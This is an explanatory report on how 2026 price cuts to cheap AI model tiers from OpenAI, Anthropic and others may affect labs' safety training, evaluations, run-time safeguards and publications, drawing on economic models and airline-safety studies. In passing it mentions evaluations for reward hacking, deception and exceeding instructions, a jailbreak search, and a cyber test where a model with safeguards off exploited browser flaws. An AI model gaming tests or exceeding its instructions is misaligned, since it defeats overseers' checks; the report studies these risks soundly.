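# How price competition on small AI models affects safety work at frontier labs

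## Small model tiers and the safety work a release can receive

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Each sells several models, called tiers, at different prices. The flagship is the most capable model in a family released together, and the models below it answer faster and cost less. Developers pay for every tier by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sharply cut the token prices of their cheapest tiers.

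Every release also involves safety work. The lab trains the model to behave well, tests what it can do and what it tends to do, and runs safeguards while people use it. Some of this work is paid for once, and some costs money every time the model runs. Price competition could therefore reduce the protection that cheap models get. It is hard to tell whether it does, because cheap models are also less capable, and a lab may have good reason to guard a weak model less heavily than a strong one.

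### The tiers and their users

OpenAI adopted its current tier names with the GPT-5.6 family in the summer of 2026. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family*, the number gives the generation and the name gives the tier, and each tier can advance on its own schedule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the family's safety tests and safeguards, describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest.

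That order lasted about two months. In September OpenAI put a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, at the top of the line-up. Schenck (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*, described Sol as "basically Astra on a budget", with Luna built for minimal cost and Terra between the two. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, likewise presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. By early December the line-up mixed three version numbers: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. Because Sol was the flagship in July but a second-tier model in November, the date of a safety result for Sol determines which tier it covers.

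Anthropic's long-standing tiers, from large to small, are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Fable is now the tier above Opus, and in October it cost a hundred times as much per token as Haiku on short prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards: Fable for general use, and Mythos, with looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted customers. Google has sold its Gemini models, also from large to small, as Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite.

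Three groups use the cheap tiers most. The first is people who pay nothing. In October 2026 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's free users, and those on its low-priced Go plan, to GPT-6 Luna, while subscribers to more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A year earlier the arrangement was less visible. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a "mini" version of each model took over once a user reached a usage limit. Most ChatGPT users do not pay, so the small model is the one most of them use.

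The second group is businesses with large volumes of routine work. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) called the two models "enterprise workhorses". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* gives the example of reading incoming invoices and entering their details into accounting software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists summaries, database queries, classification and live customer support. At such volumes, a person is unlikely to read more than a sample of the output.

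The third user is another model, usually a larger one, which directs the small model to carry out part of a task as a subagent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* describes Sonnet 4.5 breaking a problem into steps and directing several Haiku 4.5 models to work on them in parallel. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) proposes a similar split for programming, in which Sol settles the plan and Luna changes the code, writes and runs the tests, and evaluates the results. Because the small model takes the actions, good judgement in the planner is of limited help if the small model deletes the wrong file.

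### How labs make a model cheaper

Labs have four main ways to make a model cheaper and faster:

- A model with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, needs less computation for every token.
- Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), which usually makes the student better than its size alone would allow.
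- Lower numerical precision means storing the parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory and time.
- Shorter reasoning means that the model writes fewer tokens of working before it answers.

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model may think, can greatly change how long a single model takes and how much it costs to use. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Haiku to draw a pelican on a bicycle at different settings. The lowest took 7 seconds and cost under a tenth of a cent, while the highest took over five minutes and cost about 36 times as much.

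A lab can also lower a price without changing the model, which leaves its safety training as it was. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra in July 2026, it attributed the cuts to more efficient hardware use and serving software, and customers kept using the same GPT-5.6 models.

One worry about distillation is that the student may copy the teacher's skills more faithfully than its restraint. Whether this applies to a given product depends on whether its maker distilled it, and the labs differ in what they disclose. Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 state that it used distillation for the Flash models. The training sections of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 system cards cover data sources, filtering and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but do not mention distillation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the two models were made with "similar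 methods" to those behind Astra, which could equally mean distillation or separate training. Anthropic's launch post for Haiku 4.5 covers speed, price, test scores and safety results, but not how the company trained the model.

None of these documents rules out distillation, and many engineers would be surprised if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't use it. Still, findings about distilled models apply directly to the Gemini models that Google has described, but apply to Luna, Terra and Haiku only if they are distilled too.

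### Five kinds of safety work

| Safety work | What it consists of | When the lab pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training meant to make a model follow its intended rules and values | Once per model |
| Capability evaluations | Tests of what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause severe harm | Once per model |
| Behaviour evaluations | Tests of what a model tends to do, such as refuse, deceive or exceed its instructions | Once per model |
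| Run-time safeguards | Classifiers, monitors and blocks that operate while people use the model | Once to build, then on every token |
| Publication | A system card or similar report | Once per model |

"Once per model" means once per released version. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 and published a new safety report on updated versions of both in October.

Alignment training takes staff time, data and computation. Much of the work is in developing a method, which a lab can then apply to every tier. OpenAI gave all its GPT-5 models, including the small ones, training it calls safe-completions, which teaches a model to give a safe answer where older training taught it to refuse outright. Training can also replace a recurring cost with a one-time cost, which is attractive for a model with a very low token price. OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the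 prompt to stop earlier models from overwriting users' files, and a model has to process such instructions again in each new task. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model to be cautious instead.

Capability evaluations need computation and specialists. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Anthropic switched off Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and had it attack known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In four of 410 runs, the model gained the ability to execute code of its choosing. Such runs cost less on a small model because its tokens are cheap to produce, but expert judgement does not get cheaper in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 separates the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons from the ability to help make novel ones, and drawing that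 line takes expertise in weapons, whatever the size of the model.

Behaviour evaluations are broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October safety report, has sections on whether the models obey restrictions, whether they heed warnings and what they tell the user when a search tool is broken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 includes tests for reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to pass a test without doing the task.

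Measuring policy violations is expensive partly because they are rare. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations, then used automatic labelling to count violations. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. To measure a rate that low, a lab must generate and label a very large number of replies, then repeat the process for the next model. OpenAI ran this simulation only for Sol, explaining that it was still extending the technique.

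Run-time safeguards are the one kind of safety work whose cost grows with use. The GPT-5.6 family has several layers of them. Sol and Terra run with activation classifiers, small detectors that read a model's internal signals and can stop a harmful answer while the model is generating it. Other systems scan certain conversations in real time or look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Building and testing these safeguards is also expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's protections across many requests. The search continues during deployment, so some of this cost continues after launch.

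Safeguards also lose users' goodwill when they block harmless requests, so OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The cheaper tiers therefore receive some of the requests that the flagship's safeguards stopped. This is sensible if the weaker model cannot do much harm with them.

A little arithmetic shows why the division between one-off and running costs matters. Suppose a lab spends an amount *F* once on a model that goes on to process *N* tokens, and that its safeguards cost *s* for each token. The safety cost per token is then

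*F*/*N* + *s*.

On a heavily used cheap tier, *N* is so large that the first term approaches zero, but the second term doesn't fall with volume. If a safeguard costs 2% of a token's price, and the price falls by 90% while the safeguard's cost stays the same, the safeguard then costs 20% of the price. (The 2% is invented for illustration; the 90% is Anthropic's actual cut from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 on shorter prompts.) Price pressure should therefore affect run-time safeguards first. It could also affect testing, because a lab that releases new small models every few weeks has to pay *F* for each release before that release earns any revenue.

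Some safeguards behave differently from the one in the example. An activation classifier uses signals that the model has already computed, so it should add little to the cost of a token. A separate model that reads each conversation costs the same for Astra as for Luna, so it takes up a far larger share of Luna's lower price.

Publication probably takes the least work of the five. Once a lab has tested a small model, reporting the result takes little more than an extra column in a table. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5 card focuses on the two main models and puts the evaluations of the others in an appendix.

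### Price or capability

When a small model receives less safety work than a larger one, price competition may be the reason, because the lab has to match its competitors' token prices and safety work adds to its costs. Alternatively, the lab may have found that the small model could do less harm and set its precautions accordingly.

There is evidence for both. On price, Willison noted that Haiku 5.5 "exactly matches" GPT-6 Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, where its predecessor had cost ten times as much as Luna, which suggests that Anthropic was watching its rival's prices. On capability, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, the lower of the two sets of protections it applied to its 2025 models, and put Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under the stricter ASL-3. Its stated reason was that tests showed only limited risk that Haiku would help produce weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's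 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a middle-tier model, similarly states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier".

Haiku 5.5 is the more informative case because its price fell steeply while Anthropic made its cybersecurity safeguards stricter than those on Haiku 4.5, in line with the new model's greater skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The safeguards are still lighter than those on the larger models, but the danger is also lower. Pogorelec reported that in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. This pattern is predicted by the capability explanation but not by a simple version of the price explanation.

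GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret. OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards against severe harm before release. Yet OpenAI announced activation classifiers only for Sol and Terra. It says in general terms that it adapted the safeguards to each model's "capability profile". This may well be right, since High is a broad band and Luna could be near the bottom of it. But Luna is also the cheapest of the three, so price pressure would lead to the same omission.

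Cheaper model tiers are also less capable, so the most useful evidence comes from safety work that has little to do with severe harm. A model too weak to help with a cyberattack can still respond badly to a distressed person or exceed its instructions when working as a subagent. Anthropic reported remaining weaknesses in Haiku 5.5's conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. Low capability is a fair reason to run fewer weapons tests on a small model, but not to run fewer behaviour evaluations on the model that free users get.

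## How price competition could raise or lower safety spending

A lab's yearly profit on one tier comes down to a short formula:

profit = (*p* − *c* − *s*) × *N* − *F* − *L*

Here *p* is the price of a million tokens, *c* is what the lab spends on chips and electricity to serve them, and *s* is what it spends on run-time safeguards for them. *N* is how many million tokens the lab sells in a year. *F* is the one-off cost of the model's safety training, safety evaluations and safety publications. *L* is the loss the lab expects from incidents, meaning the probability of each kind of incident multiplied by what it would cost the lab in damages, fines and lost customers. *L* excludes any harm the lab doesn't pay for. The formula leaves out the other costs of developing the model.

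An example with invented numbers shows how a price cut changes the size of each safety cost relative to revenue. Suppose a lab sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $1 per million. It spends $5 million on evaluations and $0.05 per million tokens on a safeguard, then cuts its price by 80%.

| | Before the cut | After, same volume | After, five times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
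| Revenue | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Evaluations | $5 million (5%) | $5 million (25%) | $5 million (5%) |
| Safeguard | $5 million (5%) | $5 million (25%) | $25 million (25%) |

If the lower price brings in five times as much business, the evaluations go back to 5% of revenue. The safeguard stays at 25%, because its cost grows with every token.

Profit also depends on how far the serving cost falls. Suppose it was $0.60 per million tokens before the price cut, and better chips and software bring it down to $0.15. The margin after safeguards falls from $0.35 to zero, because serving and the safeguard together cost the full $0.20 price. At the higher volume, the lab loses the $5 million it spent on evaluations, before counting any incident. Without the safeguard, it would make $20 million. If the safeguard's cost also fell by 80%, to $0.01, the lab could keep it and make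 $15 million, so profit depends heavily on whether safeguards get cheaper as fast as tokens do.

Even if the safeguard takes a larger share of revenue, a lab interested only in profit would keep it as long as it prevents more than $0.05 in incident losses per million tokens. The price *p* is not part of that comparison, so a safeguard that saves the lab $0.08 is worth running whether the price is $1 or $0.20. Price competition has to affect safety spending less directly, by changing how much an incident costs the lab, how many customers safety attracts, how much a delay matters or how much cash the lab has.

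### Why competition could lower safety

Buyers will pay extra for safety only if they can recognise it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and find out what a wine is like by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced another type in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repairs are a standard example, since few drivers know whether the car needed the work. Model safety is closest to what *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls a label credence good, which has attributes that stay hidden even after use.

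OpenAI estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. A customer who read 1,000 replies would have about a 92% chance of finding no violation. With a model that broke the policy half as often, the chance would be about 96%. Hardly any customer could tell the two models apart, so a lab that drops a safeguard can undercut one that keeps it without seeming to sell a worse product.

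Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare AI with aviation software, whose safety consumers also cannot assess. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance firm, reviews the economics of accidents more broadly in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and reports that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further its maker's precautions tend to fall below the level best for society.

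Better information would not help much when the victim is someone other than the customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the person shown. The customer who made the image may be satisfied with the product. Such harm stays out of *L* unless a court, a regulator or public anger puts it there.

Labs may also skimp on safety to be early. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that its AI works safely equals its safety level, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where they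 do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, these two effects balance at a safety level of

μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the result is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Knowledge of the competition makes matters worse. Two teams that know each other's capabilities run a risk of two thirds.

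The race that Armstrong and colleagues model differs somewhat from price competition, because the first team to finish takes the whole prize, whereas the seller of the second-cheapest AI model still finds customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models a race for speed. In its main scenario, three competing labs get through a dangerous period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend that period to 69 months. But Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed and leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' goals, so the model cannot show whether a price war would reduce that effort.

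Some evidence suggests that people behave as the racing models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A lab losing customers to a cheaper rival might be similarly tempted, although unsafe choices in the experiment increased speed rather than lowering prices.

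For a cheap tier, pressure to move quickly affects safety work mainly through the release date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a lab which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In the worked example, the tier made $30 million a year in profit before the price cut, excluding the cost of incidents. Eight more weeks of testing would have cost about $4.6 million in lost profit, nearly as much as the evaluations. After the cut, the tier makes no profit, so the same delay has no direct cost. A price war can therefore weaken a lab's incentive to hurry, unless the customers it loses during a delay don't come back.

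### What could protect safety

A company that fears losing its customers may keep quality up without being forced to. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this fear is strong enough. A firm that secretly lowers its quality makes a quick gain and then loses its customers, so it stays honest only if the future profit from those customers is worth more than the gain. Under perfect competition, price only just covers cost, so there is no future profit to lose. They concluded that such firms would always cheat, even if every buyer heard about it by the next purchase.

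In their theory, a firm has reason to maintain quality when its price is above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. Frontier labs may have such a margin, since a lab cannot recover what it spent on training a model. A lab has this margin to lose if its price covers training as well as serving, but not if competition pushes the price down to the cost of serving.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, developed a similar theory, and the working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the premium. In slightly different notation, the amount by which price must exceed cost is

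(*r* / *d*) × (cost of high quality − cost of minimum quality),

where *r* is the interest rate for one period and *d* is the probability that buyers discover the true quality within it. Shapiro mentions safety features as something that buyers find hard to detect.

After the price cut in the worked example, a model costs $0.20 per million tokens to run with the safeguard and $0.15 without it. Suppose the interest rate is 10% a year. If buyers are certain to notice a missing safeguard within the year, a premium of half a cent is enough to remove the lab's incentive to drop it. If they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the premium has to be 5 cents. If the chance is one in a hundred, it has to be 50 cents, which is two and a half times the cost of the service and more than any lab in a price war could charge. According to Trout's review, reputation also works less well as the number of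 firms grows and their products become more alike.

An incident with a lab's cheap model could also damage sales of its more expensive flagship models, so the profit on those may give the lab a reason to make the cheap one safe. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, found that a firm can extend its reputation across products in this way only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. No lab has a lasting monopoly on flagships, though one that is clearly ahead may come close to one for a few months.

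Business customers are another possible source of pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training. Tsoy found that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on it than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors.

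However, the provider may spend too little on safety, because the agencies pay it for only part of the benefit. It invests more in safety when they pay by subscription than when they pay by the token, and developers pay for the cheap tiers by the token. Stronger competition among the agencies can also reduce safety spending by shrinking the profits they use to pay for it. The main model has only one provider and excludes catastrophic risk, so it applies to what customers might demand about everyday errors, but not to a price war between labs.

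According to Trout, when rival manufacturers sell close substitutes, a small improvement in safety can win many customers, and the manufacturers may even spend more on safety than is efficient. Cheap models from different labs are fairly close substitutes, so this could well apply to them where buyers can test the difference. For example, a customer can test a model's resistance to hidden commands before signing a contract, and would suffer directly if an attacker took over its agent. Competition seems more likely to improve this kind of safety than the kind that protects people other than the customer.

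The effect also depends on which customers want safety. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Spence argued that a seller cannot learn from prices how much quality is worth to inframarginal buyers, the ones who would still buy if the price went up a little. It learns only about the buyers who are close to leaving. On a cheap tier, these may be companies with millions of invoices to process, which would switch models to save a few cents and gain nothing from careful answers about suicide. Free ChatGPT users may need those answers badly, but they pay nothing, so prices can't reflect that need. If the customers close to leaving were hospitals, the same logic would push safety up.

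Trout explains that liability matters more when harm falls on outsiders, because the seller's customers have little reason to punish it. Damages and fines raise *L* regardless of token prices. They deter less in the worst cases, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Askell and colleagues think liability and regulation explain why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. The law makes these companies bear more of the cost when their products are unsafe.

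One-off safety work is also somewhat protected because its cost can be spread across sales and model tiers. Trout notes that competition can reduce this spending by dividing the market, which leaves each firm with fewer sales to spread a fixed cost over. A price cut that enlarges the market has the opposite effect, as in the example with five times the volume. A lab that uses one training method for three tiers spreads the cost further.

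Finally, labs could agree to cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues treat a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, because every lab would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it mostly benefits consumers, and antitrust law stops companies from ending one by fixing prices.

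Askell and colleagues say such cooperation is easier when labs trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. Cheap tiers fall short on several of these conditions. A lab that alone spends $0.05 on a safeguard for a $0.20 product gives up a quarter of its revenue, which a rival could keep by quietly dropping its own safeguard. Trust is also difficult because few outsiders can check a competitor's safeguards, even though anyone can look up its price. Among other remedies, Askell and colleagues suggest joint research and more outside oversight, which would make cheating easier to spot.

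### A test from the airline industry

Airlines face a similar choice. Maintenance and training cost money now and prevent rare accidents later, and passengers can't easily judge either. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tests whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986.

Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the year before. Accidents are expensive and lower profits in the year they happen, so using the earlier margin avoids mistaking an effect of accidents for a cause. The analysis used a Poisson model, a standard tool for analyzing counts of rare events, and adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska, and changes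 over time that affected all airlines.

Rose found that an airline operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate was imprecise and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines are both more profitable and safer because they have good managers.

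The link between profit margins and safety appeared strongest for small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents for the largest. The difference was sharper in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where each extra percentage point of margin at small airlines was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely.

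The parallel with AI is loose. No regulator inspects AI labs as the FAA inspects airlines, which leaves the labs more room to cut safety when money is short. But frontier labs are more like the large airlines in their access to capital, and a lab can use profits from its flagship model to pay for safeguards on a cheap one. Rose measured the margin of a whole company, so the study supports concern about labs under general financial strain more than concern about one unprofitable tier.

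Later research complicates the airline result. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from the profitability goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If AI labs behave similarly, safety may be most at risk when a lab is close to its financial target and could reach it with a small saving.

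### Four predictions

If low prices do reduce safety work on small models, the effect will probably be uneven. Labs would probably cut back first on safeguards that cost money on every token, because their cost per token does not fall as volume grows. They could do this without switching any safeguard off. In the worked example, checking only one conversation in five would bring the safeguard's cost back down from 25% of revenue to 5%. A lab could also use a smaller classifier or remove one of several layers. Labs would probably keep activation classifiers that add almost nothing to the cost of a token.

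Labs should also run their most expensive tests on the flagship model and reuse the results for the smaller models. Evaluating three tiers separately at $5 million each would cost $15 million for every new generation. Reusing results also saves time. It is easier to justify for capability evaluations than for behaviour evaluations, since a smaller model may well be more careless than the flagship.

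Labs would probably publish less about safety, though this is less certain because a report costs little once the tests have been run. A lab that runs fewer tests has less to report, and customers who choose by price give it little reason to write up the rest. Publishing bad results could also put off customers and help people who sue the lab. A lab with an unusually safe small model would still want to publish its results, so labs with mediocre results are most likely to stop.

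Labs under price pressure will probably keep safety training that is cheap to copy, especially where it can replace a safeguard that costs money on every token. They might therefore rely more on training while doing less to check that the training worked.

### Telling price pressure from low capability

A lab that ignored price might do almost the same safety work on a weak model as a lab competing on price. It would use fewer safeguards because a weak model can do less harm. If tests show that the flagship is below a dangerous level of capability, a weaker model from the same family is very probably below it too, so the lab can skip testing it. The system card would then be shorter because there would be fewer tests to report. The lab would keep safety training, which is worth having on any model if it costs next to nothing.

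The two causes can also be hard to separate because saving money on testing may lead a lab to underestimate its model. Suppose a lab tests its small model lightly to cut costs and misses something dangerous that the model can do. The lab will then rate the model's capability too low, and that rating will justify lighter safeguards. To an outside reader, the lighter safeguards will look like a sensible response to low capability.

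A low rating for severe harm is also a poor guide to everyday harm, which depends on how many people use a model. If a cheap model mishandles conversations about self-harm at half the flagship's rate but has five times as many of them, it will mishandle two and a half times as many.

The best evidence on whether price pressure weakens safeguards comes from cheap models that a lab rates as dangerous as its flagship. If such a model has weaker protection, low capability can't explain the difference, so price is a more likely cause. GPT-5.6 Luna comes close, because it is rated High but has no announced activation classifiers. Still, two models with the same rating can differ a good deal in capability. A better test would compare two models that do equally well on the same dangerous tasks but sell at very different prices.

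A price cut on an existing model can also help show why a lab removed a safeguard. If the lab removes it at the same time as the price cut, low capability is not the reason, because the model's capabilities haven't changed. Cheaper computation might be the reason, if it let the lab replace the safeguard with an equally effective one. To rule that out, an outside researcher would have to measure how many harmful answers got through before and after the price cut.

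## Price cuts, margins and safety budgets, 2024 to 2026

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, five weeks after announcing their original prices. By October, Anthropic was selling its smallest model for a tenth of the previous version's price. Such cuts could take money from safety work if they reduce what a lab earns on each token and the lab bases its safety budget on those earnings. The evidence on earnings is incomplete, and the evidence on safety budgets points more to the pressure to release quickly than to low prices.

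### Prices since 2024

Labs charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. The table gives the prices of some of the cheapest models in dollars per million tokens. Most of the figures come from the labs' announcements and price lists, including Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and OpenAI's rate card for business customers. Willison recorded the older Haiku prices, and Franzen recorded the DeepSeek price.

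| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, after a cut | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
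| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after a cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The price war of 2026 partly reversed an earlier increase in token prices. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, it charged ten times as much for input as it did for GPT-4.1 nano, which PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) called one of the cheapest capable models anywhere. GPT-6 Luna costs about the same per token as GPT-4.1 nano, but more than GPT-5 nano did in 2025.

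The performance a customer gets for the money has changed much more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on one PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. OpenAI's own comparison is closer to the average. After the July cut, it put Luna's cost per task at roughly 6% of what similar performance had cost a year before.

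Claude Haiku became more expensive over this period. Anthropic had planned to sell Claude 3.5 Haiku at the same price as Claude 3 Haiku, but in November 2024 it quadrupled the price, citing an "increase in intelligence", according to Tech.co's *Anthropic's New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already*. It cut the price by a fifth the following month, then returned to $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) shows that Haiku 4.5 still cost that much on August 31, 2026, a month after Luna's input price fell to a fifth of Haiku's.

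Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 the lighter ASL-2 protections, citing the model's low capability for severe harm. A price war is an unlikely explanation, because the company had just raised Haiku's price.

### The cuts of 2026

OpenAI made its July price cuts as businesses questioned their AI bills and Chinese labs offered similar models for less. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) names Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a Chinese rival that nearly matched the American models. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), such models also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

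OpenAI left the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged in July. Three weeks later it started a promotion that cut the price from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, according to a table on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026).

In August, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 and kept its introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Sonnet 4.6 had cost $3 and $15. In *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, Liu (2026) presents this as a response to Chinese competition and notes that GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens. Cancelling a price rise can strain a lab's budget as much as a price cut if the lab had already planned how to spend the extra revenue.

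Several cheaper models came out within days of each other in September. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had already released V4.1 Flash, and *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that it reached first place in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. On September 21, Elon Musk's company xAI promoted its Grok 4.7 on price and performance. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at a lower price than DeepSeek's model, along with GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. Mills notes that the newer releases wiped out much of Grok 4.7's advantage within 24 hours.

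Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also came out on September 22. The company said it costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. According to Franzen, GPT-6 Sol's token price is half that of Opus 5.5, which implies prices of $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, a fifth less than for Opus 5. To reach 40%, Opus 5.5 would also have to use about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work. Using fewer tokens would make safeguards cheaper too, since a monitor that reads every token would have fewer to read.

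Haiku 5.5 followed on October 7. It costs 90% less than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and 50% less for longer ones. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts the overall reduction at about 75%. The new model also splits text into smaller tokens, and Willison found that the same long prompt came to about 1.25 times as many as before. At the 90% discount, text that used to cost a dollar therefore costs about 12.5 cents.

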